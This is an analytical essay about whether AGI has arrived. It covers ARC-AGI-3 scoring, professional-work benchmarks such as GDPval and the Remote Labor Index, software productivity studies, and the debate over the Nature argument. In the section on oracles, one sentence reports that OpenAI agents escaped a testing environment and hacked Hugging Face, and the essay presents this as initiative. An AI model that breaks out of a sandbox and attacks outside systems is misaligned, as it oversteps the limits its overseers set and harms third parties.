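An unfinished level scores zero. Level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on. A system that finishes the first five levels of a six-level game in as many actions as people take, but not the sixth, scores 15/21, or 71%. If it finishes all six but needs twice as many actions as people, it scores 25%. The benchmark score is the average over all games, and no game can score above 100%.

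A system that scored 62.7% could therefore have solved nearly all of the games inefficiently, or played the early levels well and got stuck on the later ones. The score isn't the percentage of games solved.

### The human baseline

The baseline *h* is the median number of actions among first-time players who finished the level (the higher of the two middle values if the number of players is even). ARC Prize originally used the second-best player's count. Its paper *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this made scores depend too much on luck, since one fortunate early choice could set a baseline that good reasoning couldn't match. Switching to the median and allowing level scores above 100% raised results by about half a percentage point.

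ARC Prize says people can solve 100% of the games, but this claim has the same weakness as the similar one about ARC-AGI-2. It means only that at least two of the roughly ten people who tried each game finished it. Players completed every level in 145 of the 342 attempts that ARC Prize lists for the 25 public games, a success rate of 42%, and the private games are harder. All ten people who tried one public game finished it, but only two of 14 finished another.

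momom2, a forum user who read the benchmark's paper when models were still scoring below 1%, called the comparison "basically p-hacking" (adjusting an analysis until it gives the desired result). The objection was that the metric guaranteed people a high score while punishing anything slightly below human performance. That goes too far, because the games really were much harder for the models of the time than for people. But comparing "100%" with "below 1%" did exaggerate the gap, since a randomly chosen tester would have scored well under 100%.

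The same fact now makes AI look better. Players who never finished a level don't affect that level's baseline, so a system that scores close to 100% has done much better than the typical tester, who didn't finish most games.

### From 0.5% to 100% in eight months

When ARC Prize released the benchmark in March 2026, the best score was 0.50%, according to the April revision of *ARC-AGI-3*. (The Decoder reported 0.37% at the time, under the original scoring rule.) Finishing only the first level of a six-level game at the human pace earns about 5% for that game. A system that did this in one game out of ten and scored zero in the rest would get 0.5% overall.

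| Date (2026) | Model | Score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | Official test |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Official test |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.3% | OpenAI's own test, with its own settings |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Official test |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard harness |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider adapter |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | Harness not stated |
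| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.1% | Harness not stated |
| November | GPT-6.2 | 100.0% | Harness not stated |

The November figures come from ARC Prize's *Results* table, which doesn't specify the harness, but its 99.95% for GPT-6 matches the score with the provider adapter. The leading models have now saturated the benchmark, but it still separates them from other models that do well on older tests. For example, an October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2's static puzzles but only 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3.

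ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes an almost all-or-nothing pattern in which a model that understands how a game works usually plays it about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected models to solve games long before they could do so efficiently. With this pattern, a modest improvement in understanding can turn a score near zero into a high one, so the higher score doesn't mean that AI became 200 times better at learning.

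The earliest scores may also have understated the models' ability. *DiG-bench* (2026) imitated the logic of five public ARC-AGI-3 games in five text games. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.4% on the official test, cleared every level of all five. This suggests that it could work out rules and goals but had trouble when they were spread across a grid. People had been more efficient than the models on the original games, but *DiG-bench* found no such advantage on the text versions. The comparison is rough, though, because some of the original puzzles are inherently spatial.

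ARC Prize, by contrast, inferred from its own experiments that reading the grid wasn't the main obstacle, and that hand-built harnesses help mostly with games like those their makers have seen. In one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one that researchers at Duke University had built, so the model could evidently read the grid. In another, it scored 0% with or without the harness.

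### Whether 62.7% or 99.9% counts

The dispute over harnesses began before Astra. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described the company's puzzlement that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, did so badly at puzzle games. OpenAI let the model keep its reasoning from one move to the next and summarised older material when the record grew too long, which it calls compaction. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the score rose from 7.8% to 38.3%. (That is nearly a fivefold increase, while OpenAI's title speaks of tripling, so the two figures may come from different sets of games.)

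Chollet responded that harnesses containing knowledge about the benchmark are unfair, but that general settings are fair if the company didn't develop them for ARC-AGI-3 and all its customers can use them. By this rule, Astra's 99.9% is legitimate.

The scores and token counts support that view. With the provider adapter, Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every level of reasoning effort tested. With the standard harness, it scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at the maximum. On the games it solved with both, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter. Under the standard harness, Astra seems to have spent much of its effort working out things it had already understood.

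ARC Prize still defends the standard harness, partly because it treats every company's model alike. The harness also gives the model all the information it needs and lets it carry forward any notes it chooses to write. Deciding what to write down is a skill, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games this way. With the adapter, ARC Prize can't see the reasoning that the model carries over.

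But the human testers could remember their own thoughts between moves, so 99.9% is the better figure for judging whether Astra learns these games as efficiently as people, while 62.7% is better for ranking it against models that ran on the standard harness.

Neither figure fully reflects Chollet's definition, which accounts for a system's experience before the test. The score counts only the actions within a game, not how many similar games a model may have practised on in training. ARC Prize therefore makes its private games different from the public ones. There is some reason for concern, because Google's Gemini 3 once used the correct colour code for ARC puzzles in its reasoning although nobody had given it the code. People also bring years of experience to the games, so a fair adjustment would have to apply to both people and models.

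The score also leaves out cost. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. The human testers received about $13 per game they attempted, before bonuses.

### Why ARC Prize doesn't call it AGI

ARC Prize had tied its benchmark closely to AGI, writing that while the gap between people and machines remained, "we do not have AGI". This makes closing the gap necessary for AGI but not sufficient, so the statement doesn't show that the foundation moved the goalposts in September. ARC Prize points out that it had said at the launch that saturating the benchmark wouldn't prove AGI.

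Its main reason is that the test is narrow. Every game has fixed rules, a definite goal and a small set of possible actions, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. A new employee, by comparison, may have to work out which of several goals matters while colleagues change their minds. ARC Prize calls Astra a major milestone and is considering whether its next benchmarks should test open-ended innovation and AI that improves itself.

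The broader evidence on Astra is also incomplete. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed for general intelligence and found that nobody had directly evaluated the model on some of the proposed dimensions. It also warned against combining the achievements of different systems. Days after Brockman's and Huang's claims, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model produced the solution and Astra helped check it, so it doesn't count towards Astra's own breadth.

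### Learning that lasts

Both accounts of generality require a system to keep what it learns. *A Definition of AGI* tests, among other things, whether a system can recall the name of someone it met yesterday and use a balance-sheet format agreed earlier in the week. GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero on these tests of memory storage. Burnell and colleagues explain that many current systems learn only during training or from the material they are given. A conversation with these systems does not change the underlying network.

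Developers make up for this with memory outside the network. They can put a long record of past work into the model's context (the text it can take into account at one time), or let it search stored documents. An assistant with a notes file can look up the balance-sheet format on Friday if it wrote the format down on Monday. This works well for facts and instructions, but less well for skills that are hard to put into words, such as judging from experience which customers will pay late.

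Hendrycks and his co-authors call these methods "capability contortions" because they use a model's strengths to make up for its weaknesses. They argue that long contexts take a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention and fail on tasks that require experience built up over days or weeks. They also think that retrieving facts from a database can't replace memory that changes with experience. They suggest adding a module that keeps adjusting the network's internal settings as the system works.

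Burnell and colleagues would judge memory by its results and evaluate a system with its built-in tools, so a notes file would count as memory if it worked. I think this principle is right, because AGI is usually defined by what a system can do. One could still object that notes don't work well enough in practice over long periods, but evaluators can measure this.

The two Astra scores are recent evidence that memory outside the network can greatly improve performance. The same model's score rose from 62.7% to 99.9% when it could keep its reasoning and a summary of earlier play. But successful human attempts at these games took a median of only 8.1 minutes, so the result is little evidence about learning over weeks.

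ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test whether learning carries over from one game to another. The human testers played about nine games in a session and could use what they learned in earlier games to play later ones. The standard harness keeps a model's notes only within a single game, so a model could score 100% without using anything from earlier games.

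## Economically valuable work as the test

OpenAI's charter defines AGI by results, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", rather than by how broad a system's abilities are or how fast it learns. A system can master unfamiliar games and still not meet this definition, because it may be unable to do anything an employer would pay for.

Elsewhere in the charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shares OpenAI's concern for safety and comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". This is a rare written rule for being near AGI, although it defines nearness in time, and applying it requires a definition of AGI that makes clear what would count as success.

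OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI more loosely as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". The company's 2026 principles put less weight on AGI than the charter did, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). The charter's wording is still the easiest to test, because other people can inspect work and put a price on it. But the wording doesn't specify how much autonomy a system needs, what "outperform" means, how to count "most" work, or whether physical work is included.

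### What the definition leaves open

How much a system is worth depends heavily on how much supervision it needs. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, an OpenAI study of professional tasks, estimated the cost of that supervision. Experts needed 404 minutes on average to do a task, and checking a model's version took 109 minutes. If an expert tries the model once, checks the result and redoes the task when it isn't good enough, the expected time is

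time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

Here *M* is the model's time, *R* is the checking time, *w* is the chance that the model's work is good enough, and *H* is the expert's time. GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes, 90 times faster than the expert. But its work was good enough only 39% of the time, so the whole process took about 360 minutes, 1.12 times as fast as the expert working alone. With the older GPT-4o, trying the model first was slower than not using it.

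Even a model that took no time and never failed would make the expert only 3.7 times as fast if someone still spent 109 minutes checking each result. Most of the possible saving therefore depends on whether people can safely stop checking. The calculation somewhat understates the time AI would save, because Patwardhan and colleagues didn't include the time that supervisors spend checking human work.

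"Outperform" could refer to quality, cost or both. A shop might accept slightly worse product descriptions at a hundredth of the price, but a hospital couldn't do the same with diagnoses. Averages can also hide rare but serious failures. When experts reviewed the tasks on which GPT-5 had lost to a person, they rated about 3% of its failures as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. Since GPT-5 lost about 60% of the time, that is roughly one catastrophic failure in every 55 tasks. The study doesn't give a rate for the human experts, who presumably make serious mistakes too.

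The meaning of "most" depends on what we count. In an economy of 60 clerks who earn $30,000 each and 40 engineers who earn $100,000 each, a system that outperforms only the clerks has surpassed 60% of the workers, but their work accounts for only 31% of the wages. Wages are closer to the charter's phrase "economically valuable", but we would have to use wages from before the system arrived. Otherwise, cheap AI could lower the clerks' pay and make the work it had taken over seem less valuable.

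The charter also doesn't limit "work" to work at a computer, so on a plain reading, plumbing and nursing count. Most tests leave out physical work. Patwardhan and colleagues chose only occupations in which at least 60% of the tasks, weighted by importance and frequency, were digital. Even in those occupations, up to 40% of the work could be non-digital. A system without a body might therefore outperform people at most office work and still not meet the charter's definition.

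### Tasks and jobs

The definition refers to work rather than jobs, which are what most people worry about. In a hypothetical case, an insurance claims handler spends a 40-hour week on ten tasks of four hours each. An AI system does nine of them better than the handler, including reading claims, checking policies and estimating repair costs. It can't do the tenth, which is to meet people whose homes have burned down and agree on a settlement.

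The system can't replace the handler, but by doing 90% of the tasks it can greatly reduce the number of handlers an insurer needs. If an insurer employs ten handlers and can separate the meetings from everything else, one person could hold all the meetings in a 40-hour week. More likely, whoever meets the claimants has to understand the file well enough to defend the offer. If that means adding eight hours a week of checking the AI's work to four hours of meetings, each handler's caseload takes 12 hours instead of 40, and the insurer needs three handlers. It could also keep all ten and process more than three times as many claims, if it had that many.

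The share of tasks can also be misleading by itself. If the meetings took half the week, the system would still do nine tasks out of ten, but only half the work, measured in hours.

Jobs also change. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, point out that electronic calculators replaced the people who did arithmetic for a living, but couldn't do the jobs those people moved into. They think AI may be different, because a system able to do all of today's remote work would probably have the general skills to learn new jobs. But if its developers trained it separately on each task, it might be no more adaptable than the calculator.

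### Two tests of professional work

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both compare AI with professionals on realistic work, but the scores are very far apart.

For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues picked 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US economic output. People in these occupations together earn $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own past work into 1,320 tasks, each with a request and often with reference files. For 220 of them, other experts compared the human and AI versions without being told which was which. The comparison wasn't fully blind, because some models had recognisable habits and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

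For the Remote Labor Index, Mazeika and colleagues bought samples of past work from experienced freelancers, mostly through the platform Upwork. The final set has 240 projects, including architectural plans, product designs, animations, audio editing and data analysis. The AI gets the client's brief and files. Three evaluators compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The main score, the automation rate, is the share of projects on which the AI's version is at least as good as the professional's.

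| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of work | A single, fully described task | A whole freelance project |
| Number scored | 220 of 1,320 tasks | 240 projects |
| Average time for a professional | About 7 hours | 28.9 hours (median 11.5) |
| What the evaluators decide | Which version is better | Whether a client would accept the AI's version |
| Best result in 2025 paper | Claude Opus 4.1, 47.6% wins or ties | Manus, an AI agent, 2.5% |
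| GPT-5.5 in 2026 | 84.9% | 6.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 in 2026 | Not given | 15.8% |

The GDPval score for GPT-5.5 comes from Mint's April comparison, *ChatGPT GPT-5.5 vs Claude Opus 4.7 vs Gemini 3.1 Pro*, in which Claude Opus 4.7 scored 80.3%. OpenAI has since built an internal successor, GDPval v2. In November it announced that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher on the new test than the previous model did, according to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). A gain on a private test is weak evidence of how the model compares with professionals.

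The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, published in July, gives the 2026 scores on the Remote Labor Index, which aren't fully comparable with the 2025 scores. The first agents had $30 per project, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. By July, the budget had risen to $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and a second AI acted as a demanding client who sent work back for revision. Some of the increase from 2.5% to 15.8% therefore came from better set-ups.

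Success was also more common on cheaper projects. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects in the original test, but these made up only 1.2% of the total value ($1,720 of $143,991). Failed attempts add to the cost of each accepted project. If Fable 5 used its whole $150 budget every time, each accepted project would cost about $950 in AI use, more than the average project's price of $633. The actual cost was probably lower, since the Center for AI Safety set the budget so that not too many projects would reach it.

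### Why one model can score 85% and 6%

GPT-5.5 took both tests, so the gap can't be due to one test using an older model. The kind of work is a more likely cause. GDPval's tasks usually end in a document, spreadsheet or set of slides, while many of the freelance projects require professional software for 3D design, video or sound. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures. In the original study, evaluators found corrupted files in 17.6% of the AI's submissions and incomplete work in 35.7%. One typical failure was an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

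Project length probably explains little of the gap. On GDPval, models did best on tasks that took people less than two hours and worse as tasks got longer, but on the Remote Labor Index, success didn't fall as human working time rose. The Center for AI Safety therefore rejected time horizons as a way to summarise the index's results. A professional can quickly transcribe some music that current models can't, and a model can take minutes to write a program that would take a person hours.

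The tests also differ in what counts as success. GDPval's experts can prefer an AI's report even if both versions need work, and they can reject one that would have been usable. The most common verdict on GPT-5's losing entries was "acceptable but subpar". The freelance test is stricter in one way, because the AI has to match work that a professional had already finished to a client's standard. Its evaluators also know which version came from the AI, which could bias them against it, though they would have reason to reject a corrupted file even without that bias.

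Finally, GDPval's prompts give the model all the context it needs. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the relevant data, GPT-5 performed worse. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* argues that the freelance briefs are underspecified by comparison, while Mazeika and colleagues say the briefs contain enough information to complete the project. Both can be right, because a brief can be complete for an experienced architect and still leave out conventions that every architect knows.

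GDPx, a newer test that the research firm SemiAnalysis released in November 2026, helps separate these explanations. It covers 11 fields, including finance, law, software and chip design. In one finance task, the model must find facts about a company purchase among roughly 2,000 files, according to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026), a Turkish report, lists Claude Opus 5.5 first with 12% and GPT-6 Astra third with 9.6%. Every model scored zero in law, and only Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero in finance.

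Difficulty with visual software can't fully explain why models do worse outside GDPval, because law and finance don't require drawing. Having to find the relevant information is another plausible reason, though the GDPx tasks may simply be harder. SemiAnalysis also got its tasks from companies that sell training data to AI developers and benefit if current models look unprepared. Safety filters lowered some scores too, and Astra would have come first if the three fields where the filters intervened were excluded.

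Even a perfect score on either of the older tests wouldn't show that AI could take over a profession. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect AI that does better on these tests to be more useful in practice, but consider the tasks too self-contained to indicate full automation. The Remote Labor Index excludes tutoring, project management and anything else that requires talking to the client or working in a team, so it doesn't test whether AI can find out why a client dislikes a first draft and fix it, as a freelancer would.

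### Partial credit and finished work

A model's score on the same tasks can change with the scoring rule. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), the computer-use test on which GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6%, has 108 office tasks that take people a median of about 1.6 hours. The tasks have an average of 27 checkpoints, so a model can earn credit for the parts it gets right. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) also reports a stricter measure that counts a task only if the model earns a perfect score.

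Astra's score includes partial credit, while Claude Opus 4.8's score of 20.6% counts only tasks completed in full. The two scores therefore cannot be compared, and they don't show that Astra is three and a half times as good.

For example, suppose each task has 27 equally weighted checkpoints and a model has a 94.3% chance of passing each one independently. Its average partial score is 94.3%, but it completes only about 21% of the tasks (0.943 multiplied by itself 27 times). So Opus 4.8's 20.6% is compatible with a partial score anywhere from about 21% to nearly 100%. Astra's 72.6% could mean that it finished 72.6% of the tasks and scored zero on the rest, or that it completed most of every task but finished none.

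The tools can also differ. Most of the benchmark's main official results come from models that could only click and type on the screen. In *LongHorizon-Harness*, the model could also run commands directly, which is often easier for a program than using the screen.

Partial credit is useful for tracking progress because it separates a model that misses one final check from a model that does nothing. For OpenAI's definition, full completion matters more. If a payroll run is 26/27 correct, someone still has to find out who didn't get paid, and may have to check every step. The scoring rule matters in company announcements too. OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra beats Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, another test of professional work, is about partial-credit scores.

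### What happens in real use

Software is a good place to look for AI's effects outside tests, because programmers keep detailed records of their work. They usually propose changes through pull requests, which colleagues review before merging the code into the shared project.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studies pull requests at a company that had adopted what the title calls a "2x mandate". After accounting for author, month and size, AI-written requests were merged as often as others, but they took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging and received about 9% more human comments. The company kept up with the additional code largely by bypassing human reviewers. The share of all requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

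The equal merging rate suggests that AI-written code was usually good enough to use. But this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the company relaxed its checking during the same period, and a merged change can contain a fault that appears months later. The delays aren't unique to this company. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) summarises a larger study of 278,790 review conversations, which found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

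*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers. Commits, the individual changes that developers save, rose by a cumulative 40% with tools that complete lines of code, 140% with interactive agents and 180% with autonomous agents. According to MIT Sloan, these increases led to only 50% more projects and 30% more releases. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps grew moderately, but total usage didn't grow.

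Demirer and colleagues explain this with weak links, meaning that the slowest human step limits the whole process. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other. At zero, neither can replace the other at all, and higher values mean easier replacement.

The standard economic formula for this belongs to the same family of averages that Fourati uses to combine abilities. An elasticity of 0.25 corresponds to *p* = −3, which gives the scarcer input most of the influence. If AI's contribution is *x*, human effort is *h* and the two have equal weight, then

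output = ((x⁻³ + h⁻³) ÷ 2)^(−1/3)

If both start at 1 and AI then raises *x* by 180%, to 2.8, while *h* stays the same, output rises by only 24%. Even an unlimited amount of AI work would raise it by no more than 26%. The equal weights are an assumption for illustration, but the result is close to the 30% increase in releases. The result also implies that a modest improvement in the human part, or a system able to take it over, would raise output more than writing code even faster.

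Research has a similar bottleneck. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026) gave leading agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the research questions. The papers' original authors graded the results and rejected both. Two papers are a small sample, and researchers may judge other approaches too harshly after spending months on their own. Still, the agents failed at interpreting the evidence and choosing what to investigate next, and a company couldn't fix that by speeding up its approval process.

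### Missing ability or slow organisations

This evidence could mean that AI still lacks abilities that valuable work requires, or that it already has them and organisations haven't learned to use them. Patwardhan and colleagues note that electricity, aeroplanes and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy, so they wanted to measure AI's abilities directly instead of waiting for economic statistics.

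The Remote Labor Index supports the first reading, at least for the models and kinds of work it has tested. No employer, regulation or old computer system hindered Fable 5 on the freelance projects. It had up to 24 hours, professional software and a clear assignment, yet about 84% of its submissions weren't good enough. The research experiment also supports this reading. But the index's latest scores are from July 2026 and don't cover GPT-6 Astra or any later model, so we can't tell from them how much of the gap remains.

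The software studies are harder to interpret. Human review could be slow because AI code contains subtle mistakes that only an experienced programmer can find, which would mean the AI still lacks an ability. It could also be slow because the company's rules date from when people wrote all the code. For the app marketplaces, there is a third possible explanation. People have limited time to use apps, so the total could stay flat even if every new app were excellent.

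Organisations seem to be adapting. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, reports that demand for freelance work is shifting and that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. Both companies profit from such projects. The finding is consistent with clients combining AI with human work, but it doesn't show what AI could do without freelancers.

A company could test which of the two readings is right by randomly letting some low-risk AI-written changes skip human review, then counting faults over the next six months. If the unreviewed changes had no more faults than the reviewed ones, the review was mostly a habit. If they had more, the reviewers had been supplying an ability the AI lacked.

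Another useful comparison would hold the model fixed. If a firm's output kept rising for two years with the same model, its staff must have been learning to use it better. If output rose mainly when a new model arrived, the model's ability was the more likely constraint. In Demirer and colleagues' data, the gains in commits grew with each generation of tools. This suggests that better AI mattered for writing code, but it doesn't show what held back the releases.

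New firms could provide a third kind of evidence, since they have no old procedures to replace. If AI could already do most of the work in accounting or software, new firms built around it should be able to serve as many clients as their established rivals, at the same quality, with far fewer people. A fair count of those people would include contractors and any clients who check the work themselves.

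## The argument that AGI is already here, and the objections to it

Most intelligent people would fail the Remote Labor Index, since they can't animate a video or draw up plans for a house. If the standard for general intelligence is a single person, an AI could do poorly on this test and still meet it. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) makes the most prominent published case that AGI exists by that standard. The comment, by four researchers in philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and data science, appeared in *Nature* in February 2026, seven months before GPT-6 Astra.

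Others had made the claim before. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, predicted that people would one day recognise current models, despite their flaws, as the first true examples of AGI. In January 2026 Willison (2026) quoted the writer Robin Sloan, who argued that language models are "general" because their training produced something much broader than every earlier landmark system, such as AlphaGo, which engineers had trained for a particular purpose. Sloan's standard is easier to meet because it compares language models with earlier AI rather than with people.

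### The argument in four steps

The argument in *Nature* has three premises and a conclusion:

1. General intelligence requires roughly the breadth and depth of ability of an individual person. It doesn't require perfection, mastery of everything, a brain-like design or abilities beyond those of people.
2. We judge that other people have general intelligence from what they say and do, so we should accept the same kind of evidence for machines.
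3. Current language models say and do those things, across many subjects and often at expert level.
4. Therefore, current language models have general intelligence.

Erika Johnson, who described the comment for the authors' university, explains that breadth means ability in several areas, such as mathematics, language, practical reasoning and creative work, and depth means doing well in them. Chen and colleagues grant that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but they think clear cases are enough to judge by. According to *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, their clear cases are people, who have general intelligence, and a pocket calculator, which doesn't.

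### Whether one person is the right standard

The first premise rules out some unreasonable demands. As Duraisamy points out, a physicist doesn't have to make a Nobel-winning discovery to count as intelligent. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026), in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, object that human intelligence is social and collective, so AI shouldn't be compared with an isolated individual. This is a good objection to the claim that AI will soon surpass humanity, but it has less force against Chen and colleagues, who claim only that AI matches an individual, since we call individuals intelligent too.

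A more serious problem is that they don't keep to one standard. They start from a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. But they call it an anthropocentric bias when critics say that some of those tasks involve controlling a body. Daniel Story, in a comment on the Daily Nous article, finds this puzzling because the definition itself refers to humans.

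Their main example is Stephen Hawking, who kept his general intelligence even though he could hardly move for much of his life and communicated through text and synthesised speech. But Hawking could see and hear, chose his own problems, and had learned about the physical world before he became ill. Will Conner, another commenter, explains that people who think a body matters often care about feedback, meaning that an intelligent system has to sense its surroundings and adapt to them. A language model that runs a program and reads the error message gets some such feedback, so the disagreement is partly about how much is enough.

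Memory is a more important case. Suppose a brain injury leaves an experienced accountant unable to form new memories. She still knows tax law and can reason through an unfamiliar problem, but an hour later she has forgotten both the problem and the client. David Duffy, also commenting on Daily Nous, compares language models to people with such conditions and doesn't think the conditions rule out general intelligence. That seems right. But the accountant couldn't run a three-month audit or learn next year's tax rules. She has general intelligence but can't do a large share of the cognitive tasks that other people can.

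*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post replying to the comment, objects that Chen and colleagues slip from talking about general intelligence to using the term AGI. The distinction matters because, if a language model is like the accountant, it may have general intelligence without being AGI as usually defined.

Chen and colleagues also deny that intelligence requires a system to set its own goals. They compare language models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked. Conner objects that general intelligence may include forming new goals in new situations. An oracle that always answered correctly would be intelligent in some sense, but it couldn't run a shop, because a shopkeeper has to notice problems nobody has asked about.

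The comparison with an oracle also fits current systems less well than it did in February. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, as Information Age reports. This took initiative, though an agent can show initiative in a task it didn't choose.

### Whether behaviour is good enough evidence

Chen and colleagues argue that we infer other people's intelligence from conversation and problem-solving because we can't look inside their heads. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces their argument to functionalism, the theory that a mental state is defined by the role it plays, whatever it is made of. But one can accept their premise about inferring intelligence without being a functionalist, because it treats behaviour only as evidence of intelligence, not as intelligence itself.

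Tim Maudlin replied on Daily Nous with an old counterexample, a machine that looks up its responses in a table listing a sensible response to every possible typed message. The machine could converse as well as a person, but only the people who wrote the table would be intelligent.

Nobody could build such a table. With 26 letters and a space, there are 27¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁴³, possible messages of 100 characters, but the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A machine of practical size has to produce most of its answers in some other way, which might involve intelligence. Maudlin considers size irrelevant, because the table shows that intelligent-looking behaviour without intelligence is possible in principle. He is right that behaviour doesn't prove intelligence, but a machine nobody could build does little to weaken behaviour as evidence. He adds that language models are unintelligent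 systems with generally good outputs, but this assumes what he needs to show.

His other, better argument is that when we judge whether something is intelligent, we should use everything we know about it, including how it came to exist. A quick look is usually enough to identify fruit in a shop, but not if we know that people have worked hard to make convincing imitations. Similarly, we have a reason to check language models more carefully than we would check a person, because engineers trained them on vast amounts of human writing.

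Vannacci (2026) goes further in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*. He argues that we don't need intelligence to explain a language model's behaviour, because we already know that a statistical process for predicting the next token produces it. He would accept that a system was AGI only if its known mechanism couldn't fully account for what it did. But some mechanism accounts for everything a computer does, so it is hard to see how any computer could meet this condition. Knowing that a model predicts tokens also doesn't explain how it finds a correct proof, just as knowing that neurons fire doesn't explain how a mathematician finds one. Leon Bergen, one of the four authors, told Johnson that researchers lack a detailed account of how these abilities emerged.

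We can infer less about an AI model than about a person from a few good answers or an hour of conversation, because a person's abilities are more closely linked. Human experts rarely fail at easier versions of problems in their own field, so we would be baffled if a mathematician who solves olympiad problems got a simple sum wrong when someone reworded it. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said in February 2026 that AI models do behave like this, according to Sharma, in *Current AI systems lack consistency, continual learning, says DeepMind CEO*.

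Chen and colleagues are right that we credit people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than AI has already provided. But we have much better reasons to generalise from one person to another than from people to machines, so we need to see a wider range of behaviour from a machine before we draw the same conclusion.

*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, describes a study in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources under the same conditions. They often reached the same verdicts, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models still answered confidently. Quattrociocchi and colleagues conclude that similar behaviour doesn't show whether the underlying process supports good judgement. But the researchers found this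 difference by looking at more behaviour, so the example is a reason to improve behavioural tests rather than to reject behavioural evidence.

### Whether current systems behave like generally intelligent people

Chen and colleagues divide the evidence into three levels. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second includes olympiad gold medals, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few people achieve. They argue that leading models have reached the first two levels.

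They are clearly right about the first level. In an experiment by other researchers at their university, judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, much more often than they recognized the actual humans as human. A perfect imitation would only have done as well as the humans, so the judges must have been responding partly to something other than intelligence, perhaps a chatty manner. The dispute is about whether the second level leaves out abilities that rarely show up in a conversation or an exam.

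**Gary Marcus** thinks the models are too unreliable. R&D World describes an October 2025 talk in which he said they mislabelled the parts of an elephant, drew five hands when asked for three, and generated wiring diagrams that might kill someone. He thinks these errors all occur because the systems imitate what they have seen and can break down when a task differs from their training. He says he wrote about this problem in 1998.

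His examples are older than any model released in 2026, and newer models may not make the same mistakes. Astra's success at the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 is also evidence against his explanation, although those games have fixed rules. He, Quattrociocchi and Capraro argue that AI solutions to open mathematics problems come mainly from quickly searching existing techniques. But a lot of good human mathematics also recombines existing techniques, so their argument shows at most that the models hadn't reached the third level.

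The three also cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. This is weaker evidence, because the forecast predates the models of 2026 and slow adoption could keep the gain low even if the models were intelligent.

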